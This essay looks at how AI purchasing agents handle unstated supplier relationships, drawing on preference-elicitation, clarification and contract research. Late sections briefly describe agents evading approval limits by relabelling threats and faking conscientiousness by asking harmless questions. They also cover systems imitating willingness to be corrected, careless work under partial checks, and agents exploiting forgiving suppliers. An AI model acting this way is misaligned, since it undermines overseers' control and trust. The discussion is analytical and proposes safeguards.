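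Claude models thus refused refunds in one setting and gave away stock in the other. Part of the contrast may come from training, since the models were of different generations. Part may also come from the people involved, since simulated customers sent emails that could be ignored, whereas Anthropic's staff kept pressing, joking and asking again. If persistence sways agents, they will favour the supplier that complains most, and the one that quietly rushes orders may do badly.

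### Colleagues who sent agents to trade

Anthropic later tried agents on both sides of a deal. In Project Deal, 69 employees had $100 each to spend on one another's belongings in a week-long market, and Claude models did all the bargaining. Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions, and the agents didn't check back with participants after that. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

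The owners seemed content with their deals. On average they rated them near the middle of a seven-point scale, where the midpoint meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. Those people sold for less and paid more, usually by a few dollars, yet rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did. The negotiation style people asked for made no clear difference to the results.

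A principal's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that its agent did well. The manufacturer would have even less reason to complain than the employees did, because it can't see the favours its supplier has decided to stop doing, while the employees could at least see the price they got.

The participants were also colleagues, and staying on good terms with a coworker is surely worth more than $22. An agent that haggled hard over a second-hand snowboard could have annoyed someone its owner needed at work. The published results cover prices and the owners' own ratings, but not whether anyone thought less of a colleague afterwards. Any annoyance may have been slight, because everyone knew that this was an experiment and that the agents were negotiating.

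### What firms delegate

Firms have mostly used AI purchasing agents for small, standard contracts, such as Walmart's replenishment orders, and kept the largest deals for people. The best-known figures come from Walmart's first pilot, in Canada, which used software from Pactum. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues reported them in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, when DeWitt worked for Walmart, so they are the company's own numbers. The software negotiated with suppliers that had usually received standard terms because no buyer had time for them. It reached agreement with 64% of those it approached, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% and lengthened its payment terms to an average of 35 days. In return, the software could offer suppliers terms such as longer notice before Walmart ended a contract.

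Those trades turn parts of a relationship into written terms. Walmart's system bargained for a right to extra time to pay, which the supplier in the running case gives the manufacturer as a favour. A notice period gives the supplier some assurance that dealings will continue, which it would otherwise have to infer from the buyer's behaviour. An agent can negotiate either term without estimating goodwill. Rushed orders are harder to put in writing because neither side knows when the next emergency will come or how large it will be.

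Of the suppliers in the pilot, 83% found the system easy to use and liked being able to make a counteroffer. This is the closest thing to evidence on supplier satisfaction, and it deserves some weight. A small supplier that had received a standard form every year might well prefer a chatbot that lets it reply. But Walmart asked suppliers about the system rather than their relationship with the company. A supplier can find a negotiation convenient and still decide to do no more than the contract requires. A supplier that hopes for more orders also has a reason to be polite in a survey by its customer.

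The pilot also provides little evidence about what happens when an agent replaces a buyer who knew the supplier. Nobody had been negotiating before the pilot, so the agent had no existing understanding to break, as it would if it replaced the manufacturer's purchasing manager.

Firms decide what to delegate mainly by contract size, which is easy to look up but doesn't closely track relational value. The lack of a cheap gasket can stop a production line, and a supplier that will deliver one on a Sunday may be worth more than a much larger supplier whose product any competitor could replace. A firm that sorts contracts by size will hand some of its most useful relationships to the agent with the narrowest mandate. It would do better to ask factory-floor workers which suppliers have helped them in an emergency, and not delegate those contracts, whatever their size.

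Keeping a person responsible for the rest is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Soltes observes that holding managers accountable for their agents assumes the managers monitor those agents, and that much of the promised efficiency disappears if someone has to be involved in every decision. A manager who oversees thousands of small renewals will probably look at the ones where the price went up, where the agent may have been protecting the relationship.

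Simulations can show how an agent behaves under a narrow mandate, because researchers can record every message and rerun the same year, but not what a real supplier would have done next. Deployments involve real suppliers, but firms choose the contracts that seem safest and publish the savings. No published study of either kind has followed supplier relationships for several years.

A large buyer could test this fairly easily by taking a few hundred similar suppliers and assigning half at random to the agent and half to human buyers for three years. If the theory is right, the agent would get better prices early on. The firm would then compare late deliveries, price rises during shortages, answers to urgent requests and the number of suppliers that stopped bidding. The test would need to be long because industrial contracts come up for renewal far less often than people order from a catalogue,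 and even the retailer that antagonised its catalogue customers needed 28 months and a comparison group to find out what a discount had cost it.

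## Ways of finding out what a principal has not said

An agent with a renewal due this week does not have the three years that a large buyer could spend finding out what its suppliers' goodwill is worth. It can ask its principal what they want, or it may be able to infer this from the wording of the instruction or the firm's past conduct. *Elicitation* means any of these methods. Researchers developed several of them for robots, whose designers also forget to mention things they would not want to lose.

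### Reading the instruction as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine a robot on its way to a pot of gold. Its designer, Alice, expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Then it comes to lava, which she never thought of. A robot that treats that reward as a complete statement of what she wants drives into the lava.

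Their remedy is to treat the stated goal as evidence about the true one. The robot considers many goals that Alice might really have, and works out how well her stated goal would have served each of them in the places she had in mind:

P(stated goal | true goal, setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how well the robot would do by the true goal if it followed the stated goal in that setting. β is higher the better Alice is at writing goals. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal. Alice's setting had no lava, so a goal that forbids lava and a goal that ignores it explain her instruction equally well. The robot can't tell which she meant, and its probabilities reflect that uncertainty.

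The same reasoning applies to "renew at the lowest price". Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 70% chance that the manufacturer means to keep buying from the supplier and a 30% chance that it means to leave after this order. If the person who wrote the instruction had an ordinary renewal in mind, in which the supplier has plenty of customers and no buyer can force a bad deal on it, both kinds of manufacturer would write the same words, so the instruction gives the agent no reason to change its estimate.

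Now suppose the writer of the instruction knew that the supplier was short of orders. A manufacturer that meant to stay would probably have added a warning. Perhaps only 20% of such manufacturers would send the bare instruction, compared with 80% of those that meant to leave. The chance that the manufacturer means to leave then rises to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. The agent therefore needs to know when the writer gave the instruction and what they knew at the time, much as agency law expects of a human agent. A standing instruction from before the supplier's troubles doesn't permit the agent to exploit them.

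Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps called Lavaland. Alice's maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions, where it could recognise each kind of terrain. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to sort the terrain into Alice's categories, partly because it could mistake lava for the target. A purchasing agent that has filed a rushed order as an ordinary sale has a similar problem, because it doesn't recognise that there is a favour to protect.

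The robot stayed out of the lava because it planned for the worst of the goals it thought plausible. An agent that planned this way would give up likely gains, because it would leave the supplier alone even if it was 90% sure that the manufacturer was leaving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid good surprises, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

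A single instruction is weak evidence of what a principal values, but a purchasing department has written hundreds that an agent can compare. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate goal for each of several settings, then combines them as independent evidence of a single true goal. If the manufacturer wrote "lowest price" for 40 suppliers and "lowest price, but ask me first" for two that had helped it in emergencies, the difference suggests that it values its relationship with those two and cares mainly about price with the other 40. This evidence is weaker if the other 40 instructions came from a template that nobody reread.

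### What the principal has taken trouble to keep

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, look for evidence of unstated preferences in the room where a robot starts work. In their example, Alice tells the robot to go to the purple door and doesn't mention the fragile vase in the way. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

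Their program considers different sets of wishes Alice might have. For each set, it simulates how she might have behaved until now and calculates how likely that behavior was to leave the room as the robot finds it. It picks the wishes that make the room's current state most probable, and the robot then pursues them together with the stated goal. In the tests, the robot went around the vase. It also harvested apples without being told to, because it found some already in a basket.

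The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a chance to break it, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked over it. The same problem can arise with a supplier that the manufacturer has kept for ten years. If the manufacturer turned down lower prices from rivals every year, it presumably values something besides price. But if nobody ever asked for another quote, the ten years may only show that changing suppliers is a nuisance. An agent should count the occasions when the manufacturer could easily have left, which may be far fewer than the years it stayed.

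What an agent infers also depends on how long it assumes the principal has been acting. When the program assumed that Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still worked out what to avoid, but it got worse at working out what she wanted done. Picking only two apples in that much time suggested that she didn't care much about apples. Similarly, an agent that assumes the manufacturer reviews all its suppliers monthly might see that the manufacturer has asked for better terms only once and conclude that it doesn't want them.

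People also depend on things they have done nothing to preserve. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which their method would not recognise as something people want. The supplier's favours may be similar, because the supplier maintains them and the manufacturer may have done nothing to preserve them. The manufacturer's past conduct then wouldn't show how much it would miss them.

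The agent then has to weigh its instruction, which calls for a change, against the wishes it has inferred, which usually favour leaving things alone. Shah and colleagues could adjust the balance in their tests because they had written the true goal and could measure the results against it. A purchasing agent has no known goal to check against. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

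*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots that could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of someone using it. None of these tests involved a firm's records, which are messier than these test environments but contain more information. The manufacturer's order system has the dates of rushed orders, and its accounts show which late payments the supplier accepted. An email in which the purchasing manager turns down a cheaper quote and explains why would be better evidence than either.

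Shah and colleagues' program could mistake habit or weakness for a real preference. It allows for people making random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake, so it would treat a manager who passed up $60,000 because she hates arguments as someone who valued the supplier at about that much or more. Bernstein's warning against reading leniency as a lasting preference also applies here.

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they define a person's welfare by what the person prefers. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the preferences that count are those people can form with accurate information and considered judgement, which may differ from the ones they have. This suggests that the agent should ask what the manager would choose if she knew about both the saving and the favours, and give less weight to what she did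 when she knew about neither. But the theory concerns individuals, and a manager's informed preference may not be what is best for her employer. An agent could also pass off its own opinion as her informed preference, so it should check with her when it can.

Searching emails also raises a privacy problem, because the people who wrote them expected only each other to read them. A salesman may have told the manager about an illness or about his firm's money troubles. An agent that searches the emails for favours will also learn about those troubles, and could use them to press the supplier for better terms. It might leak what it reads, and a court might treat the manufacturer as knowing all of it. The order system and the accounts contain most of the useful dates and little private material, so the agent could start there and ask the manager about the rest.

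### Getting agents to ask

Language models don't reliably ask about goals a person hasn't stated. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models saw a person's plan but only some of the person's goals. In one puzzle, the person wanted three things done with a set of blocks, and the model was shown only one. Across 100 problems, none of the models asked a question. The prompts told them to name the hidden goals in a single reply, which gave them little reason to ask, so they might ask more in a real conversation.

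Telling a model to ask clarifying questions isn't enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models with such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training models with two rewards. A model earns the first when the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely, and the second for asking when a request is ambiguous and answering when it isn't.

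*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't settle what the agent should do. "Renew at the lowest price" is clear enough if the supplier has never done more than its contract requires, but it becomes unclear once the agent finds in the files that the supplier has rushed orders when it didn't have to. An agent that doesn't look at the files won't know that it has anything to ask.

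*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, beyond a certain number, further questions about a software task often brought no improvement or made the results worse, because the replies added irrelevant material. The paper trained a model to ask questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The test used simulated users, and a real manager would probably lose patience sooner.

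Other researchers use the agent's own uncertainty to decide when it should ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent report several measures of its uncertainty at every step. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next.

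This is the right principle for the purchasing agent, but the tests are easier than its job. When a software request leaves something out, the work tends to go wrong in a way the agent can see. In one example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the agent asks its question after a tool call has failed. When the purchasing agent presses a supplier for a lower price, the supplier signs and the price drops, so nothing prompts the agent to wonder whether it should have asked.

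An agent also needs some idea of what might matter before it can choose a question. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about asking people to compare options. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so whoever picks the questions already relies on a theory of what people value. An agent that has never heard of suppliers doing favours could ask the manufacturer 20 questions about delivery dates and still not learn of any favours. A firm can easily fix this by adding one standard question about past favours to the agent's checklist.

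The wording of a question can shape the answer. "Shall I protect our partnership?" and "Shall I take a $60,000 saving?" describe the same choice but will probably get different replies. Edelman and colleagues warn that once a user accepts a system's suggestions, the system may treat them as the user's own values. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows that advice can mislead even when every statement in it is true. If developers reward an adviser for seeming helpful at the time, it gains by stressing an option's surprising features, and in the paper's numerical example the user gets no benefit from consulting it. A purchasing agent should put the saving and the dates of the favours in the same message, and withhold its recommendation until the manager has replied.

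Managers also adjust their instructions to suit the agent they think they have. In another of Immorlica and colleagues' examples, a user slightly misstates her goal to correct for the agent's known bias, but this leaves her worse off because she doesn't know which options are available. A manager who thinks AI agents are too soft may write "lowest price, no excuses" and mean something milder. An agent that takes this literally will be harsher than she wants, but one that assumes every manager exaggerates will be too soft for those who don't.

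### When a question is worth its cost

The running example shows how much an answer can be worth. The squeeze gains $60,000 and, for simplicity, is assumed certain to end a relationship worth $190,000. If the manufacturer plans to leave anyway, it has no relationship to lose. Suppose the agent puts the chance that it plans to leave at 0.3.

If the agent squeezes the supplier without asking, the expected result is $60,000 − 0.7 × $190,000, a loss of $73,000. So if it doesn't ask, it should leave the supplier alone and gain nothing. If it asks, and the answer is certain to be right, it squeezes only when the manufacturer is leaving. The expected gain is then 0.3 × $60,000, so the answer is worth up to $18,000.

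| Chance that the manufacturer means to leave | Expected result of squeezing unasked | Better choice without an answer | Most that a certain answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | loses $120,500 | Don't squeeze | $3,000 |
| 30% | loses $73,000 | Don't squeeze | $18,000 |
| 63% | loses about $10,000 | Don't squeeze | about $38,000 |
| 90% | gains $41,000 | Squeeze | $13,000 |

The better choice switches at 130/190, or about 68%, and the answer is worth most at that point. The agent whose principal knew that the supplier was short of orders is in the 63% row, so even that agent shouldn't squeeze without asking. At 90%, an agent that can't get an answer should squeeze, but asking would still spare the manufacturer a one-in-ten chance of losing $130,000.

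Ten minutes of a manager's time is worth very little by comparison. Waiting for her reply does little harm either when the chance of leaving is 30%, because the agent would otherwise do nothing. At worst, the supplier finds other customers in the meantime and the $18,000 is lost.

Whom the agent asks matters much more. Suppose the person who replies is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is "leaving" or "staying". If they say "leaving", the chance that it's true rises from 30% to only 63%, which is still too low to justify the squeeze. The agent would do the same thing whatever they said, so their answer is worth nothing. An answer starts to have value at about 83% accuracy, and at 90% it is worth about $7,100. The purchasing manager may not have heard that the factory plans to make the part itself, in which case the agent should ask whoever plans production.

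For a supplier a thousandth of the size, the same answer would be worth at most $18, which hardly justifies interrupting anyone. But the agent could send a list of 500 such suppliers and ask which ones the manufacturer expects to drop. Together, the answers would be worth up to $9,000.

These calculations treat the relationship's $190,000 value as known. If it were worth only $46,000, the lowest of the estimates based on Kenyan rose buyers, asking about the manufacturer's plans would be pointless, because the squeeze would be profitable whatever those plans were. The agent might then learn more by asking the factory how often it needs parts in a hurry.

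### Preferences and the reasons behind them

A yes or no from the manager settles one renewal, but an agent that handles hundreds of them needs to know what she looks at when she decides. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an interview for finding this out, called *moral graph elicitation*. The interview was meant for deciding how chatbots should behave, but its questions would suit a purchasing department.

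A chatbot asks people what they pay attention to when they make a particular kind of choice. If someone replies with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan is meant to protect, or asks for a story about a time when they acted on it. It writes the answers on a card. People then read short stories in which someone moves from the value on one card to the value on another, and they judge whether that person has become wiser. Their judgements link the cards into a map called the moral graph, in which each link applies only in a certain context.

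Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three contentious questions, including how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Of the participants, 97% produced a card, and the median session took 15 minutes. The result was a graph of 85 values, and 89% of participants thought their own value had been placed fairly. Approval doesn't prove that the cards were accurate, though. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, people with weaker agents were about as satisfied as everyone else. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing one might sway people.

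An agent could ask the purchasing manager when she last let a supplier off and what she considered when deciding. She might say she checked whether the supplier had helped during a breakdown and how much spare stock the factory had. The agent can look up both facts for other suppliers, whereas a rule like "be good to good suppliers" would give it nothing specific to look up.

The manufacturer would have to drop the step of the interview that discards "merely instrumental" criteria, such as whether a restaurant is open, for someone choosing where to meet an old friend. The manufacturer values its supplier largely because the favours save it money, so the method as designed might keep the manager's sympathy for the salesman and discard the rushed orders.

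Edelman and colleagues build on this work to criticise the usual ways of representing what people want. Preferences, they argue, record which option someone ranks higher but not why, and reduce acts with a social meaning, such as applauding a performance, to private gains. Free text, they say, has no structure to keep its interpretation consistent. A model told to be helpful, for example, has to work out afresh what helpfulness means when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. They propose "thick" models, which record values along with their reasons and social context, but admit that these are still mostly theoretical.

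Preferences can include the value of a relationship, since economists generally use the word for an overall ranking based on everything a person considers relevant. A principal can rank "pay $60,000 more and keep the supplier" above "pay less and lose it". Edelman and colleagues accept that preferences can technically include concern for other people and for norms. In the manufacturer's case, the favours are worth money, so a figure of $190,000 leaves out little that should affect the decision. The figure is also easier to check than a statement of values.

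The missing reasons are a more serious loss. If the manufacturer builds up enough spare stock that it no longer needs rushed orders, the $190,000 is wrong, and the agent can't tell that from the figure alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as something people construct from their values, norms and reasons, which makes them useful evidence of what matters but a poor final target. Few researchers draw this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The practical answer for a purchasing agent is to keep both the figure and a sentence explaining where it comes from.

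Edelman and colleagues also argue that letting a model ask follow-up questions only defers the problem, because the model has no standard for what counts as an adequate answer. This objection is fair when an agent tries to learn everything its principal values, but it is weaker when the agent is handling a single renewal and only needs to know whether it may threaten to leave.

### Disagreement and change

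In a real firm, the finance director may want the $60,000 while the factory manager wants the rushed orders, and both can claim to speak for the principal. The manufacturer example has so far ignored such conflicts, and the robot experiments assume only one person, Alice. Shah and colleagues suggest that a later version could treat the environment as the work of several people with different goals and look for what they have in common. If no department has ever threatened this supplier, for example, that restraint is probably the firm's own policy.

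The moral graph handles some disagreements by assigning each value to a context. Finance and the factory might agree that price comes first when cash is short and the relationship comes first otherwise. But Klingefjord and colleagues have no solution for conflicts in which one side can win only if the other loses. If the finance director's bonus depends on savings and the factory manager's on output, a better interview won't reconcile them. The agent should take the question to someone responsible for both budgets and report what each of them said. Otherwise it will tend to follow whoever set it up.

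Even a clear answer goes out of date. A manager who says "leave this supplier alone" in January is thinking of the supplier as it is then, and by June it may have a new owner who charges for every rushed order. The agent should store the date and the reason with the answer, and ask again when something happens that could undermine the reason, such as a takeover or a refused request. If such an event raises the chance that the manufacturer will leave to even 5%, asking again is worth up to $3,000.

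The firm's records lag behind its relationship with the supplier. Ten years of rush orders will still be in the files after the supplier stops accepting them, so the agent should look first at the most recent requests and how the supplier responded.

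## Proposed designs for agents that take relationships into account

An agent that has read the order history and asked the purchasing manager what she wants still needs a rule for using what it has learned. Researchers have proposed several rules, and others follow from how firms already use contracts and approval limits. The rules differ mainly in the source the agent relies on to decide how much a relationship should count.

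### Scoring the agent on the relationship

The most direct remedy for a narrow mandate is to score the agent on results beyond its own task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an idea from the economics of incomplete contracts. If nobody can write down everything an agent should do, the best solution may be to sell the agent the firm, so that it bears all the consequences of its choices. Software can't own a firm, but a designer can include those wider consequences in its score. The manufacturer could score its purchasing agent on the factory's total costs for the year, including production lost because a part was missing. However, this score arrives late and depends on much besides purchasing.

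Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, instead represents the relationship as a number that changes after every offer. A seller's agent names a price, and a buyer's agent has a cap, the highest price that leaves its principal the required share of the value. Offers above the cap increase the "relationship distance", r, which is 1 when relations are good:

r′ = min{r̄, 1 + ρ(r − 1) + γA(p − c)₊}

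Here r′ is next period's distance, p is the offer and c is the cap. (p − c)₊ is the amount by which the offer exceeds the cap, or zero if it doesn't. γ is the damage per dollar of excess, ρ is the share of existing distance that remains after one period, and r̄ is the maximum distance. A is 1 if the buyer can tell who made the offer and 0 otherwise. The model divides the seller's profit by r, so a distance of 2 halves it. An offer above the cap does damage even if the buyer rejects it, because it reveals what the seller was willing to try.

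The seller's agent doesn't know how highly the buyer values the goods. It can choose a price that any buyer would accept, or a higher one that only a keen buyer would. The best policy is to choose the lower price whenever it protects at least as much future profit as the higher price is expected to add today. In Xie's numerical example, an agent with a short horizon chooses the higher price, an agent with a long horizon chooses the lower one, and for horizons in between the choice depends on the current distance.

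The manufacturer's agent is a buyer, so it damages the relationship by offering less than the lowest price the supplier considers fair. Suppose that price is $230,000 when the supplier is short of orders, and each $10,000 below it adds 1 to the distance r. Suppose also that the favours are worth $10,000/r a month, that ρ is 0.78, as in Xie, and that the maximum is too high to matter. Squeezing the price to $200,000 then raises r from 1 to 4. This reduces the value of next month's favours to $2,500, and the value recovers slowly after that. At δ = 0.95, the lost favours come to about $44,000, more than the $30,000 gained by going below $230,000. The agent should therefore stop at $230,000, which still saves $30,000 on the usual price.

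The loss would be larger if the supplier's goodwill also covered nine other parts, because the manufacturer would lose favours on all ten but gain no more from squeezing the supplier on this one.

These figures are guesses, though the formula can make them look like measurements. Xie suggests estimating the damage and the recovery by varying offers and watching later business, but the paper is analytical and has no data. The formula can also recommend very bad behaviour. Each extra step of distance does less damage than the one before, so a large offence does less damage per dollar gained than a small one. If the agent could force the price down to $150,000, it would gain another $80,000 and lose about $66,000 of favours, so it would go ahead. Xie also notes that an agent able to predict which customers forgive quickly could exploit them. Such an agent might treat a patient, long-standing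 supplier worst.

A fixed minimum for offers would prevent the extreme cases. Designers could also credit the agent with only part of each dollar it saves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point about self-driving cars, which are easy to reward for speed but not for being considerate to other drivers. Designers may have to weaken the reward for speed so that the less reliable reward for consideration can have its full effect.

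### Filling the gaps from norms

An agent could follow the customs of the trade instead of estimating what goodwill is worth. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that when an agent's instructions don't cover a situation, it should predict whether the community around it would condemn the action it is considering, and lower that action's score if so. They compare this to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imagined observer through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. In hard cases people can turn to lawyers and courts, and an AI agent might need something similar. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat predicting norms as a separate research problem from learning preferences, because a group's norms can't be reduced to what any one member wants.

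Such an agent would probably not invent rival quotes, and it would pay for the scrapped steel when it cancelled an order. It is less clear whether it would refrain from squeezing the supplier by threatening to go elsewhere, since buyers do this all the time and few people in the trade would condemn it. The favours matter because of the history between these two firms, which a general rule about buyers doesn't take into account.

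An agent could also ask what the two firms would have agreed to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems approximate the agreements rational parties would form, using shortcuts that save effort but lose some accuracy. Edelman and colleagues describe two such methods. The agent can imagine the negotiation (virtual bargaining) or ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way (universalization reasoning).

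If the manufacturer and the supplier had discussed slack months in advance, the supplier would have wanted some protection before making parts that fit only one customer's machines, and the manufacturer would have wanted a discount. A price of about $230,000 is a plausible compromise. And if every buyer squeezed its suppliers in slack months, few suppliers would make specialised parts. Both arguments count against squeezing the supplier, and neither requires an estimate of what the favours are worth. But the compromise depends on how much bargaining power the agent assumes each side has, so an agent seeking a low price can justify one by assuming the supplier is weak.

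An agent also has to learn which customs are norms. Edelman and colleagues point to research in which agents look for group behaviour that individual desires don't explain. This method could miss the favours that the manufacturer needs its agent to notice, because a supplier that rushes orders in the hope of future business is acting out of self-interest.

### Keeping the contract until the other side breaks it

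Sajja and colleagues defined a *rational conditional complier* as a benchmark for the language models in their catering game. It treats the contract as a limit on what it may do, and picks the most profitable plan that has at least a 95% chance of keeping the contract if the other side keeps it too. If it sees the other side break a term, it switches to the best strategy against a cheat, which in the catering game is to stop trading.

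It may be rational for an agent to keep its promises even when it could gain by cheating. Repeated dealings, reputation or penalties may make honesty profitable. An agent may also do better by committing itself to keep its promises, because others will then agree to contracts that they would refuse to make with a likely cheat.

In the tests, when two compliers played each other, they kept the contract in about 99% of weeks. Against a customer that never paid, the complier playing the caterer lost nothing, while Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 on average before it stopped delivering.

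At renewal, though, the complier would threaten the supplier to get the $60,000. That is the most profitable plan, and the threat breaks no term because the old contract has ended. The complier would also have been too strict earlier. The supplier was late four times in two years, and the complier would have stopped trading with it after the first.

Even an honest partner sometimes breaks a contract. In 2.8% of games, a complier playing the caterer did so although the customer had kept to it, presumably because ingredients ran short or spoiled. If a firm carried the rule over from one contract to the next, accidents at this rate would end about half its relationships within 24 contracts.

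Softer responses to a shortfall would help. Some contracts in the catering tests let the customer deduct the shortfall from the next payment, or let the caterer make it up in a later delivery. A purchasing agent could try these remedies first and stop trading only after repeated failures, much as cotton merchants do. To prevent the squeeze as well, someone would have to add the unwritten terms to the list of things the agent must respect.

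### A charter for each relationship

The manufacturer could put those terms in a *relationship charter*, a short document that the agent must read before it makes a threat, files a claim or cancels an order. The idea extends the scaffolding that Hadfield and Bozovic described in Californian firms' contracts. A charter for the supplier in the running case might read:

- The supplier rushed orders for us in March and October and accepts payment up to 20 days late. We want both to continue.
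- When it is short of orders, ask for a discount, but go no lower than $230,000 and do not threaten to leave.
- Ask the production planner before claiming anything for a late delivery.
- This charter lapses after a year, or sooner if the supplier changes owner or starts charging for rushed orders.

The agent would quote the relevant line in its report so the manager could check the agent's interpretation. The charter leaves out the $190,000 figure because the agent doesn't need it to follow these rules, and the supplier could exploit it if it leaked.

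The manufacturer might show the supplier part of the charter. It should keep the line against threatening to leave private, because a supplier that knows about it can refuse every discount. But the two firms could share two promises, that the supplier will give a discount when it is short of orders and that the manufacturer will pay its usual price promptly during shortages. Each firm could then tell more easily whether the other had broken their understanding.

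A supplier has little reason to rely on promises that the manufacturer can change at will. Yao and colleagues found that AI sellers in one-off deals refused to invest when the buyer could renegotiate. If the manufacturer wants the supplier to keep making specialised parts, it should make one or two terms legally binding, such as six months' notice before it moves its orders elsewhere.

One charter can cover hundreds of later instructions, and the agent can draft it from the order history for the manager to correct. Charters still take work, and the difficulty of describing relationships may be why principals leave them out of their instructions. That is a good reason not to write thousands of charters, but spending an afternoon on them for the few dozen suppliers that have helped in an emergency seems worthwhile.

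### Limits above which a person decides

For the rest, the manufacturer could let the agent bargain as usual but require it to ask before doing anything that might end a relationship. The agent might have to ask before threatening to leave, making a formal claim or cancelling if the relationship is more than three years old or the favours at risk are worth more than $5,000. The squeeze meets both conditions, so the purchasing manager would decide.

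The amount at risk is a better trigger than the size of the contract, since a cheap gasket can matter more than a large order. A relationship's age is easy to look up and tends to track its value, but only roughly. A new supplier that is still judging the manufacturer may take more offence at a threat than a long-standing supplier would, so the first year of a relationship may need its own limit.

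Xie recommends a similar layered design. The agent has firm spending limits, accepts a deal on its own when it is confident, and asks for specific evidence when it isn't. It asks a person only when resolving the open question is worth more than the delay. Xie also shows that a person's review adds nothing if certified documents would settle the same question for free. The agent should therefore ask the manager about things the files don't contain, such as a plan to make the part in-house.

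If the agent decides whether a limit applies, it can avoid the limit by calling a threat "an update on our options". It could also appear conscientious by asking many harmless questions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to seek human input might indicate that an advanced AI system shares its designer's goals, because such a system loses less by being corrected. But they warn that a system could imitate this willingness by asking only where it has little to lose. Separate software could hold back any message that mentions leaving or a rival supplier, and the manager could read a sample of the messages the agent sent without consulting her.

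A firm could also raise an agent's limits as the agent proves reliable. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes an authority ladder on which an agent gains or loses permissions after regular reviews. In Su's simulation, replacing the ladder with a fixed level of authority cut the return on resources by 48%. That figure is weak evidence about the agent's judgement, because some tasks in the simulation required more authority than the fixed level allowed.

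### Agents with a past and a future

Su proposes giving an AI agent a lasting identity, a memory, and resources and authority that depend on its record, so that it has the kind of stake in the future that a human buyer has. Su claims that an agent that considers its future resources when it acts will behave as though it values the future, but doesn't claim that the agent has feelings.

Suppose careful work takes the agent 3 units of effort and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work takes 1 unit and succeeds 60% of the time. The principal checks half the results and pays a bonus of 10 for each success it confirms. Careful work then brings the agent 0.5 × 10 × 0.9 − 3 = 1.5 per task, and careless work brings it 2, so the agent does better on a single task by being careless. Under Su's theorem, if the principal permanently withdraws the bonus after a failure, careful work becomes the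 better choice once the agent's continuation factor reaches (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25.

Under that formula, careless work always ends the bonus and careful work always preserves it. If the bonus ends only when a check finds a failure, the threshold in this example rises to about 0.71, because careless agents often keep the bonus and careful ones sometimes lose it. An agent therefore needs a much more secure future than the theorem implies.

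There is little evidence that the prospect of future work makes an agent perform better. Removing tenure from Su's simulation changed the return on resources by only 0.1%, which Su attributes to the simulated agent already having enough reason to work well. In a separate experiment of 240 runs with two language models, prompts that described incentives had no detectable effect on success, while more computing resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%. By contrast, telling models about future contracts sharply reduced cheating in the catering game. The two results may be compatible, since incentives could lead a model to keep a promise without making it better at a scheduling puzzle.

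Su's work also concerns the relationship between an agent and its own principal. A lasting agent could help with suppliers even if the prospect of future work doesn't affect its behavior. It would remember the rushed orders, and the supplier would know which firm it was dealing with and what that firm had done before.

Other traders could use such records too. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the systems of identity and registration that let people and companies hold each other to account. But they warn that longer records aren't always better. Designers would have to decide whether one accidental breach should count against an agent permanently. In one theoretical study they cite, cooperation always breaks down if long-lived traders can tamper with their records.

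A record also deters little misconduct if its owner can easily start again. Xie shows that the penalty for bad conduct can't exceed the cost of a new identity. If the manufacturer could give its agent a new account for $500, the fear of a bad record would prevent only misconduct that gained the manufacturer less than $500.

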